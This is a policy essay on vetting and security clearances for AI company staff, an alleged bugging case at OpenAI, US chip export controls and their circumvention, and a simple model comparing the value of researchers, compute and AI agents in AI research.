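The government has continued to influence who may use new models, mostly by choosing organisations rather than nationalities. In late June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI released the model first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

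Under this approach, foreign researchers are better off if an approved organisation can share a model with its whole staff, as the 26 June letter allowed. But officials have not promised to allow this for future models. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process in Trump's executive order. He also confirmed that no other department had to approve the Anthropic letter, whereas the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications. One cabinet secretary can therefore impose another such ban within a day.

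Clearer rules may exist that have not been made public. On 1 July Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials and AI companies were close to agreeing on voluntary standards that would clarify who can use advanced models in the United States and abroad. Many details of the new process were still confidential in August, according to *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026).

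The restrictions have also affected allies. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House asked the two companies in September to hold models back from British testers until American systems were secure. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's launch a few months earlier.

In November the Commerce Department published a rule on remote access, but it concerns advanced chips and servers in data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). As of early December 2026, no published rule appears to settle whether a foreign employee of an American AI company needs a licence to use the company's newest model.

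## Security clearances and personnel vetting at AI companies

Personnel vetting means checking each employee's background, contacts and finances, before and during sensitive work, to decide what that employee may see. The June order instead treated all of Anthropic's foreign persons alike, whatever their job or history.

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. An AI company's own vetting determines whom it hires and which of its systems they may use. Neither gives a person the access that the other controls, so an engineer with a clearance has no right to see a company's model weights. The companies' commercial models are not classified, so most of their staff have never needed a clearance.

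### How a US clearance works

People can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency, or a company with classified work, sponsors them for a job that requires access to classified information. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, compare the answers with official records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

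An official then decides the case under a directive called SEAD-4, which has applied across the government since 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover matters such as allegiance, foreign ties, money, alcohol, drugs, crime and the handling of protected information. Each lists facts that count against an applicant and facts that can outweigh them. For example, an engineer with large debts may still pass if the debts came from a divorce and a repayment plan is working. The official considers the person as a whole, but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

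Many AI researchers would find the guideline on foreign influence the hardest to satisfy. An American citizen who was born in Shanghai and phones her parents there every week would have to show that Chinese officials probably could not use them to pressure her.

Non-citizens are almost completely excluded. A 1995 executive order lets agencies give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the government would be willing to release to that person's country. This leaves practically nothing for a Chinese citizen, and a green card does not help. A clearance requirement would therefore exclude the long-settled permanent residents whom the June order almost certainly did not affect.

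People who hold security clearances stay under review. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes "continuous vetting", in which the government monitors criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new signs of risk. This has largely replaced reinvestigating people every five or ten years.

In 2025 a top secret clearance typically took around eight months. Mitch and colleagues describe a substantial backlog of investigations, although it had shrunk by 24 percent by May of that year. An applicant who is denied normally receives written reasons and can appeal within the government. Applicants can get little further help from the courts, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

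### The nuclear precedent

People who want clearances for AI researchers often point to nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 act that replaced it, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory, and anyone who works with it needs a clearance. Vetting is only one part of this system, which protects a body of knowledge. A cleared physicist who quit would still be committing a crime if they explained a warhead design to a foreign government from memory.

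The system's most famous failure was the removal of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory while it built the first atomic bombs. In 1949 he advised the government against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which earned him powerful enemies. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance, citing his communist friends and relatives, his conduct during the war and his opposition to the new bomb. He asked for a hearing, which lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954.

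The case raised a real security question, because Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the government had known about this, and about his political past, for years, and had kept renewing its trust in him. The hearing was unfair. The commission's lawyer used classified documents that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with those lawyers. The hearing board found him loyal but still voted two to one against him. The commission agreed by four to one on 29 June, a day before his clearance would have expired anyway.

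The decision to revoke Oppenheimer's clearance removed an adviser whose advice had become unwelcome, but it protected almost no secrets because he already knew them. In 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm voided the decision because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. Klaus Fuchs, who did give bomb designs to the Soviet Union, had worked at Los Alamos because British officials had vouched for him.

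Clearances could be misused in a similar way in AI, where researchers often disagree in public with officials and their own employers about what is safe to build. If a researcher's job depended on a clearance, an official who disliked the researcher's views could end a career without having to prove a crime. Written reasons and appeals reduce this danger, but Oppenheimer lost his clearance despite having a form of both.

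Vetting at nuclear power stations is a less dramatic model, and closer to what an AI company could do with the staff it already has. Operators must check the identity, work history, credit and criminal record of anyone who enters sensitive areas unescorted. They also arrange a psychological assessment, and supervisors watch for worrying changes in behaviour. Under federal rules, the operator decides who gets access, must give rejected workers the reasons and a review, and may admit foreigners.

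### Proposals to lock down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the issue to a wide audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that leading labs were protecting technology of enormous military value about as well as an ordinary start-up protects its code. He wrote that thousands of people could learn the most important secrets with hardly any background checks. He wanted researchers to work in facilities like those used for classified government material, with clearances, constant monitoring and much less freedom to leave. He also thought that, at this stage, protecting the secrets behind training methods mattered even more than protecting the model weights.

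Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the government should treat only the most dangerous models, and the methods behind them, as state secrets. Staff working on these models would need federal vetting and a clearance, while low-risk models would stay unregulated. Arnold compares the companies that build high-risk models to private nuclear facilities. The line between high and low risk is hard to draw. If most of a company's researchers work on one leading model, and that model crosses the threshold, nearly all of them would need a clearance.

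RAND has proposed five security levels for AI systems, graded by the attackers they could withstand. The first level is enough against amateurs, and the second is enough against professional criminals looking for an easy target. A company can expect to resist insiders only from the third level up. The fifth is meant to hold against the most capable governments, even when they make theft a top priority.

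Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* describes a programme in which federal agencies would develop a screening process for staff with access to sensitive systems, trying to balance security against the speed of hiring. Companies would secure every route to the model weights so that no insider acting alone could copy or alter them. Staff would have a clear way to report threats to the government, and a few key people might need special protection.

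Nevo lists several ways a foreign government could use people to get at a model, including bribery, extortion and placing its own candidate in a job. Screening is most useful against the last of these, because a false identity or an undisclosed employer leaves traces. It helps somewhat against bribery by revealing who is badly in debt, but it does much less against extortion. A check can show that an engineer has a brother in Tehran who could be threatened, but she has done nothing wrong, and the company cannot protect him. Limits on what any one person can copy help against all three methods, which is a good reason to spend on them first.

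### Three employees under a graded scheme

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, propose vetting employees more closely the more access they have. They would make this vetting part of a technology control plan, a set of written access rules of the kind that defence and chip companies have used for decades. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

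The table shows how the scheme might treat three hypothetical employees. The need for a colleague's approval in the last row follows from Nevo's point about insiders acting alone.

| Employee | Background check | Control on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen on a work visa who builds the company's phone app | Immigration status, and a search for the name on government lists | No access to weights or unreleased models |
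| Canadian citizen on a work visa who tests whether unreleased models can help make weapons | The same, plus a review of travel, foreign contacts and business ties | The company logs every prompt and answer |
| US citizen born in Shanghai who can copy model weights | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, the SEAD-4 factors and continuous vetting | A colleague must approve any copy |

The app engineer would barely notice the vetting, because the company already has to confirm that he is allowed to work in the United States, and checking a name against lists takes minutes. Nobody would ask about his debts or relatives. Khawam and Schnabel expect most employees to fall into this group.

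The tester is harder to categorize because the model's answers to her may be controlled technology. An AI company therefore has to record her questions and the model's replies, whereas a defence company can log who opens a stored file.

Her background review would follow a test from US arms-export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar a person. The company would look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, or business ties. This is fairer than a ban by passport, but it could still count against someone who regularly phones their parents in Beijing, because the calls are continuing contact with Chinese nationals. A sensible reviewer would ignore the calls and look for stronger ties, but the wording does not require this.

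If the tester were Chinese, she might be kept out of some tests even if the review found no problems with her conduct, because export licensing also depends on nationality. The government's policy is to deny licences for releasing arms data to Chinese nationals, and a company cannot always tell in advance whether a model's answer will fall under arms rules or ordinary export rules. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that a company would probably have to keep her away from some weapons tests altogether, but could let her use its models for other work.

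Under a graded scheme, an engineer with access to the model weights would face something close to a clearance investigation. Suppose a routine check two years into the job shows that he owes $200,000. The debt isn't evidence that he is disloyal, but it makes him easier to bribe. The company could suspend his ability to copy weights, keep him on other work, and restore his access once he has dealt with the debt. If the company's only decision were whether to employ him, it would have to either ignore the warning or fire him.

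The scheme works less well for ideas. A researcher who designed the training method for the next model may have no access to its weights and never run a weapons test, yet could tell a competitor how to reproduce much of the result. If Aschenbrenner is right that training secrets matter more than weights, this researcher belongs in the top group. But it is much harder for a company to list everyone who heard the important part of a meeting than everyone with permission to open a file, and the list of people who heard changes every week.

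### What companies and the government do now

AI companies' security departments increasingly resemble those of defence contractors. According to press reports cited by Mitch and colleagues, some companies had begun vetting staff more closely by 2024 to prevent intellectual property theft. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and an FBI veteran of almost 24 years runs its corporate security. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. At Meta, employees outside the superintelligence lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

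Anthropic also told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It warned that governments and competitors could pressure staff after they joined. None of the companies has published enough to show whom it rejects, why, or whether a rejected person can challenge the decision.

A company investigating its own staff cannot see intelligence files. It may learn that an applicant once worked for a small consultancy in Moscow, while only the government knows that the consultancy is a front. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to help. It could extend full clearances to AI staff who don't work on federal contracts, though this would exclude non-citizens. It could run a tailored background investigation without granting a clearance, which might include foreigners but would need new legal authority. Or it could check the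 names of people in sensitive jobs, submitted by a company, and return a simple pass or fail.

The third option has precedents. Port workers in the United States go through identity, criminal and terrorism checks to get an access card. Chemical plants once had to check their staff against a terrorism watchlist, and that programme identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access. But these checks mainly screen for criminals and terrorists. A skilled engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service will usually have a clean record, so whether the checks catch that person depends on whether the agencies already suspect them.

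In early June 2026, a week before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed a memorandum that could lead to government help with vetting AI companies' staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", alongside shared intelligence and joint security exercises. That phrase is the memorandum's only mention of vetting AI companies' staff, and it does not specify which staff, what standard they would have to meet or whether foreigners could take part. The memorandum also creates no rights that an employee could enforce in court.

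The 120 days ended in early October, and no agency appears to have announced a vetting service. On 30 November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still urged Washington to treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. According to Arnold, a bill in Congress, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the National Security Agency write a security "playbook" for highly sensitive AI systems. A playbook could recommend vetting without requiring any company to do it.

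State law limits the vetting that companies can do on their own. Most leading labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment. California also bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application.

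Lyons's objection is reasonable where a report would reveal how investigators identified a spy. But the right to a copy of the report also lets an innocent applicant find out that the investigator has confused him with another man of the same name, and many Chinese names are very common. Mitch and colleagues warn that government databases can flag people wrongly because the records are incomplete or out of date.

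Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could withhold sensitive information from the company and give it only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the Californian procedures for only a few sensitive jobs. Under the first arrangement, an engineer might lose access for reasons that even the employer does not know. People who are refused an actual security clearance normally receive written reasons and can appeal. Any vetting service under NSPM-11 would need similar protections to avoid the problem in the Oppenheimer hearing, where one side relied on evidence that the other could not see.

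### The recording device at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives use. He pleaded not guilty in November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

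In *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, Kanchwala (2026) describes the allegations in the criminal complaint. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, but cameras showed him near it on several dates. He had also used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and executives' locations. On 5 October he allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found his bag elsewhere in the building with a second, similar recorder inside.

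Officials say the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). They have not charged the accused engineer with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. But prosecutors told the court that he had frequent WhatsApp contact throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. WIRED reported this, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

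The evidence of espionage looked weaker by late November, when a judge who had earlier kept Alfozan in custody agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of spying or trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The trial is due to start in January 2027.

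If the allegations are true, vetting probably would not have prevented any of this. A search of government lists would presumably have found nothing. Alfozan worked on OpenAI's product team, and a graded scheme would put an ordinary job there in its lowest group, where nobody reviews foreign contacts. Even a deeper review might have passed him, because the arms-export test is aimed at embargoed countries, and Saudi Arabia is not one of them. At least some of the alleged messages came after OpenAI had hired him, but continuous vetting relies on databases, which do not contain private messages. It is also lawful to listen to a job offer from abroad.

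A rule that staff must report contacts with foreign officials might have revealed the messages if he had obeyed it. The more promising signs were in the building and on the company's own systems. An engineer who had no reason to be in the executive conference room was allegedly asking where executives met and appearing near their door. OpenAI found the device within about two days without first identifying a suspect through vetting, though a locked door would have been better still.

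Two earlier cases also suggest that screening at hiring has limits. Linwei Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying its files, so he probably had no plan yet for a check at hiring to find. The Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* describes two Twitter employees who gave Saudi officials private information about users, including critics of the Saudi government. A citizenship requirement would have excluded only one of them, because Abouammo was an American citizen. Better limits on who could access user accounts would have applied to both.

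### Clearance for everyone, or for a few

A company that required clearances for all of its staff would lose its non-citizens first. How much safety it would gain depends on how much likelier they are than citizens to leak. If non-citizens make up a share $n$ of the staff, and each is $r$ times as likely to leak as a citizen, then removing them cuts expected leaks by

$$\frac{nr}{nr + (1-n)}$$

The true share of non-citizens at AI companies is not public, but consider a hypothetical company of 3,000 people in which a fifth are non-citizens. If non-citizens are no likelier to leak than citizens, removing all 600 of them would cut leaks by 20 percent. If they are three times as likely, it would cut leaks by 43 percent, which still leaves more than half. Some difference in risk is plausible because foreign governments can more easily put pressure on their own citizens.

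The 600 also take their knowledge with them. If only 2 percent joined Chinese competitors, that would be 12 experienced engineers, and their moves would be lawful unless the government had also classified what they knew. There are far fewer publicly known cases of staff at American AI companies stealing secrets. The company could reduce its losses by moving non-citizens to less sensitive projects, though many would presumably leave for an employer that gave them more meaningful work.

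Clearance requirements would also affect citizens. A company that hires 1,000 people a year and waits eight months for each clearance would have almost 670 new employees waiting at any time. Temporary clearances would shorten the wait for some. Some candidates would fail the vetting or never apply, because of past drug use, relatives abroad or dislike of the questions.

Deep checks on everyone also produce more false alarms than a security team can handle fairly. Suppose 3 of the 3,000 employees work for a foreign government, and investigating everyone catches two of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the other employees. The company then has about 62 suspects, 60 of whom are innocent. If it investigates only the 100 people who can access the weights, it gets about two false alarms and can look into each one properly. It would miss any spy outside that group, so it still has to keep the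 other 2,900 away from the weights.

Requiring clearances for all staff to protect model weights would almost certainly do more harm than good. Mitch and colleagues list damage to recruitment as the first drawback of government vetting, and note that checks aimed at espionage and terrorism may also miss insiders who are careless or want money.

The case for clearances is stronger for training methods, because the methods would then be classified. An engineer who passes a company's checks can resign, move to Beijing and join a competitor. The company can sue over trade secrets, but it has trouble proving that a former employee is using an idea from memory. If the method were classified, passing it on would be a serious crime wherever the engineer lived. The threat of prosecution would deter people who want to return to the United States or who have family there, but it would do much less to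 deter someone who had left for good. To create this deterrent, the government would have to classify much of what AI researchers now discuss freely with colleagues, many of whom are not citizens.

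## People and chips compared as points of control

The main alternative to controlling people is hardware controls, which restrict the sale, shipment or remote use of advanced chips and of the machines that make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is unusually easy to govern because governments can detect, withhold and measure it, and because a handful of companies control its supply. Sastry and colleagues give compute the top rating on all four features and give researchers, whom they call "talent", a lower rating on each.

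Two more features matter to a government that wants to slow a rival or keep a secret: whether anyone can copy a resource, and whether a country that loses it can replace it. The ratings in the first four rows of the table come from Sastry and colleagues.

| | Advanced chips | Researchers and engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Can a government detect it? | High: large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | Medium: jobs and journeys leave records, conversations do not |
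| Can a government withhold it? | High: a seller has to deliver a physical object | Medium: borders stop people but not what they know |
| Can a government measure it? | High: chips have published specifications | Low: skill has no unit |
| Does it come from few suppliers? | High: one company makes most of the best chips | Medium: many universities train people, few companies give them frontier experience |
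| Can anyone copy it? | No: a plant has to make each chip | The person no, the knowledge yes |
| Can a country replace it? | Slowly, if it also lacks the machines to make chips | Usually, except for a few people |

Governments can quite easily detect an engineer's move to another country. Border officers record a move from San Francisco to Shenzhen, and the new employer may announce it. But officials cannot observe what the engineer tells colleagues in a meeting, which is what a government worried about leakage most wants to know.

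People also react to restrictions, while chips that are refused an export licence stay in the warehouse. A refused visa applicant can go to Toronto instead, and an American executive in Shanghai can change citizenship. Researchers can withhold their labour, too. Sastry and colleagues cite the Google employees whose protests led the company to pull out of Project Maven, a military AI contract.

When controls on people fail, it is often because skill is hard to measure. A chip rule can set a limit in units of processing power, but there is no such unit for a researcher's skill. Citation counts vary between fields and favour older scientists. Officials therefore use things they can check, such as nationality or an old degree, which are poor guides to what someone knows.

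Chip supply is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Universities in dozens of countries train AI researchers, but experience of building frontier models is much more concentrated.

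A researcher can teach a training method to twenty colleagues without losing the knowledge, and once a secret has leaked, no government can get it back. A chip, by contrast, can do only one job at a time, and its owner cannot make another by studying it.

How easily people and chips can be replaced is harder to judge from history. German universities could freely replace their bombed buildings, whereas American controls try to stop China from making or buying substitutes for the chips it lacks. China can train more researchers without anyone's permission, and already trains more than any other country.

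### How Chinese companies get around chip controls

In practice, people also get around hardware controls. Advanced chips are small and valuable, so a company in a country with looser rules can buy some legally and pass them on. Because of this risk, the American rule of November 2026 requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster.

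Chinese companies may also have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Quartz (2026) reports that this left an opening for Chinese companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia to acquire Blackwell chips, among Nvidia's most powerful, without a licence. The Commerce Department's export bureau closed that opening on 31 May 2026 with guidance stating that sales to any company with a Chinese parent had needed a licence since before the Diffusion Rule (BIS, 2026). Sellers had been unsure for a year whether this requirement applied.

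The largest gap was remote use. A Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre, send its training code over the internet and bring back the finished model weights, without importing any chips. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in this way at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length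 in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

That is far below the tens of thousands of chips that frontier training typically uses. A Chinese company would gain little by renting 500 chips in each of twenty places to stay under it, because the rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as a unit, and chips that cannot exchange data quickly are of little use for training one large model. The word "know" is a greater weakness in the rule, because a customer can hide behind a reseller. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule has not yet taken full effect.

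American policy has moved in both directions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, since 15 January 2026 the government has considered some sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming that it would refuse them. Sellers have to certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply. The November rule also abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights, even as the United States tightened control of chips.

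Early reports suggest the remote-access rule matters a great deal. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

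These are forecasts, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off. Chips are also only one of the constraints. One source blamed the delay at Z.AI partly on safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have built against distillation, or training on another model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes pressure from both the government and American competitors. Z.AI has already adapted to some extent. In late November it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with a new design that, the company says, matches models about three to four times its size.

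Prices also provide some evidence. The cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November, and data centres in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices move for many reasons, but a sudden loss of Chinese customers would lower them. Even with these caveats, the evidence for chip controls is much stronger than for any control on people. No Chinese company is publicly known to have postponed a model because a government kept engineers away from the company.

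Under hardware controls, American chip companies lose sales, Asian data centres lose tenants, and governments in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil see their companies apply to Washington for licences. Controls on people mostly burden individuals, who may have no lawyers and no other market for their skills.

Controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers they might not otherwise have had. Sastry and colleagues count this "decoupling" among the main risks of governing compute. If China eventually makes enough good chips, the United States will have lost both the market and the leverage. AMEC's rapid growth suggests that China is already well on its way to replacing foreign suppliers of some kinds of chipmaking equipment. Progress is slower for the most advanced equipment, since ASML's best machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A government that cares mainly about the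 next three years can reasonably accept the risk of decoupling, but it is more worrying for one that expects to compete for twenty.

### Whether people or compute are scarcer

A restriction does the most damage when it removes the resource the rival is shortest of. The most direct evidence about researchers' own experience is a CSET survey with more than 500 participants. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that they worried more about shortages of talent and data than about compute, with few differences between universities and industry.

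The survey's other answers are less clear. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that summarised the survey, 59 percent of respondents thought compute had contributed most to AI progress over the previous ten years, but only 40 percent expected it to contribute most over the next ten. When asked why they had revised projects, more than three quarters named access to compute as a problem. CSET warned that researchers may exaggerate their profession's importance.

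The survey is also a poor guide to China today. *Compute Survey 2022*, CSET's archive of the survey materials, dates it to June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT and the first major American chip controls on China. People also adapt their ambitions to their equipment. A professor with eight chips does not try to train a frontier model, and so would not report the lack of 20,000 more as an obstacle.

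Leaders of Chinese companies give a different answer. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He was much less worried about talent, saying that the world's 50 best people might not be in China but that perhaps DeepSeek could train such people itself. Chinese executives want Washington to lift its chip rules, so they have an interest in blaming them. But their companies' behaviour supports what they say, since the companies went to considerable trouble to rent chips abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if they had plenty at home.

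Economists also ask how easily a company can make up for a shortage of staff with more compute, or the reverse. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek with data from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements, each of limited use without the other, if it is below 1.

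Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, which means good researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for instance by designing smaller, cleverer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu's second model gives the opposite result. It uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run instead of its raw compute, because a realistic experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow. The estimate is then −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

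Both results rest on 27 yearly observations of four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this is the same as assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Nobody yet knows whether people and compute substitute for each other in AI research, but the answer makes little difference to most policies on people.

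### What losing people would cost

Suppose that a country's yearly research output $Y$ depends on research labour $L$ and compute $K$, with equal weight on each:

$$Y = \left(0.5L^{r} + 0.5K^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad r = \frac{s-1}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is undefined at $s = 1$, where its limit, $Y = \sqrt{LK}$, is used instead. $L$ and $K$ both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If the country then loses 20 percent of its research labour and $s = 1$, output falls to $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.894, a loss of 10.6 percent.

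| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost if 20% of labour goes | Output lost if 80% of labour goes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 11.1% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 55.3% |
| 2.5 (substitutes) | 10.2% | 46.1% |

If a country loses 80 percent of its staff, the effect on output depends heavily on whether compute can stand in for people. If it loses 20 percent, output falls by about 10 percent, because labour has half the weight, and the elasticity $s$ hardly changes this. The exception is an elasticity very close to zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where output depends only on the scarcer input. Losing a fifth of the staff would then cut output by a fifth if people were the bottleneck, and would have no effect if chips were.

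Real policies remove far less than 20 percent. The Carnegie Endowment's data on NeurIPS 2025 include roughly 4,000 authors working in China. If a policy removed 100 typical members of this group, research output would fall by a little over 1 percent.

If $K$ is set at 0.5 instead of 1 to reflect China's shortage of chips, losing 20 percent of labour reduces output by 7.7 percent when $s = 0.5$, because many of the researchers were already waiting for machines. When $s = 2.5$, output falls by 12.3 percent, because the country was relying on its people to make up for the shortage. Chip controls could therefore make controls on people less effective or more effective, depending on $s$.

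How fast the country replaces its losses matters much more than whether $s$ is 0.5 or 2.5. If it never replaces the lost 20 percent, then with $s = 1$ it loses a total over five years equal to about 53 percent of one year's output. If it fills half of the remaining gap each year, by training graduates or hiring from abroad, the total is about 20 percent. A country that produces thousands of AI researchers a year can replace an ordinary engineer quickly.

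The formula's most important weakness is that it treats every researcher as equal. If a handful of people decide which experiments to run, losing them could waste everyone else's work, and training a successor may take years. The formula also ignores duplicated work, so it can overstate the effect of losing researchers. Teams in a large field often pursue the same idea, and losing one of three such teams may not slow progress.

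People and compute have equal weight in this example, so taking away 20 percent of either does the same damage, but the share a government can realistically take differs. Moonshot expects that its release interval could double. If releases are a fair measure of output, that would halve its output, which at $s = 1$ is the effect of losing 75 percent of its compute. A loss of that size is at least imaginable for a company that rents much of its computing abroad. To do equal damage through people, a government would have to remove three quarters of Moonshot's researchers, most of whom live in China.

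### When AI agents do part of the research

The example so far assumes that people do all the research, but AI agents now do some of it at the leading companies. Suppose agents supply half of $L$ and can do any task that people can. Losing 20 percent of the people then removes only 10 percent of research labour, and output falls by about 5 percent whichever value of $s$ applies.

Agents run on chips, so automation also makes compute more important. A country that lost 20 percent of its compute would have less for experiments and fewer agents to plan them. If the agents' labour falls in proportion, output drops by about 15 percent. In this example, losing a given share of chips does as much damage as losing the same share of people before automation, and three times as much once half the labour is automated.

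The figure of half has some evidence behind it. The most detailed outside study of the matter is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI.

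Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share at less than half, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them. Suppose labour and compute contributed equally to the doubling, each multiplying output by about 1.41. With $s = 1$, labour must have doubled to have that effect. If the number of people had stayed the same, agents would then be supplying as much research labour as the people do.

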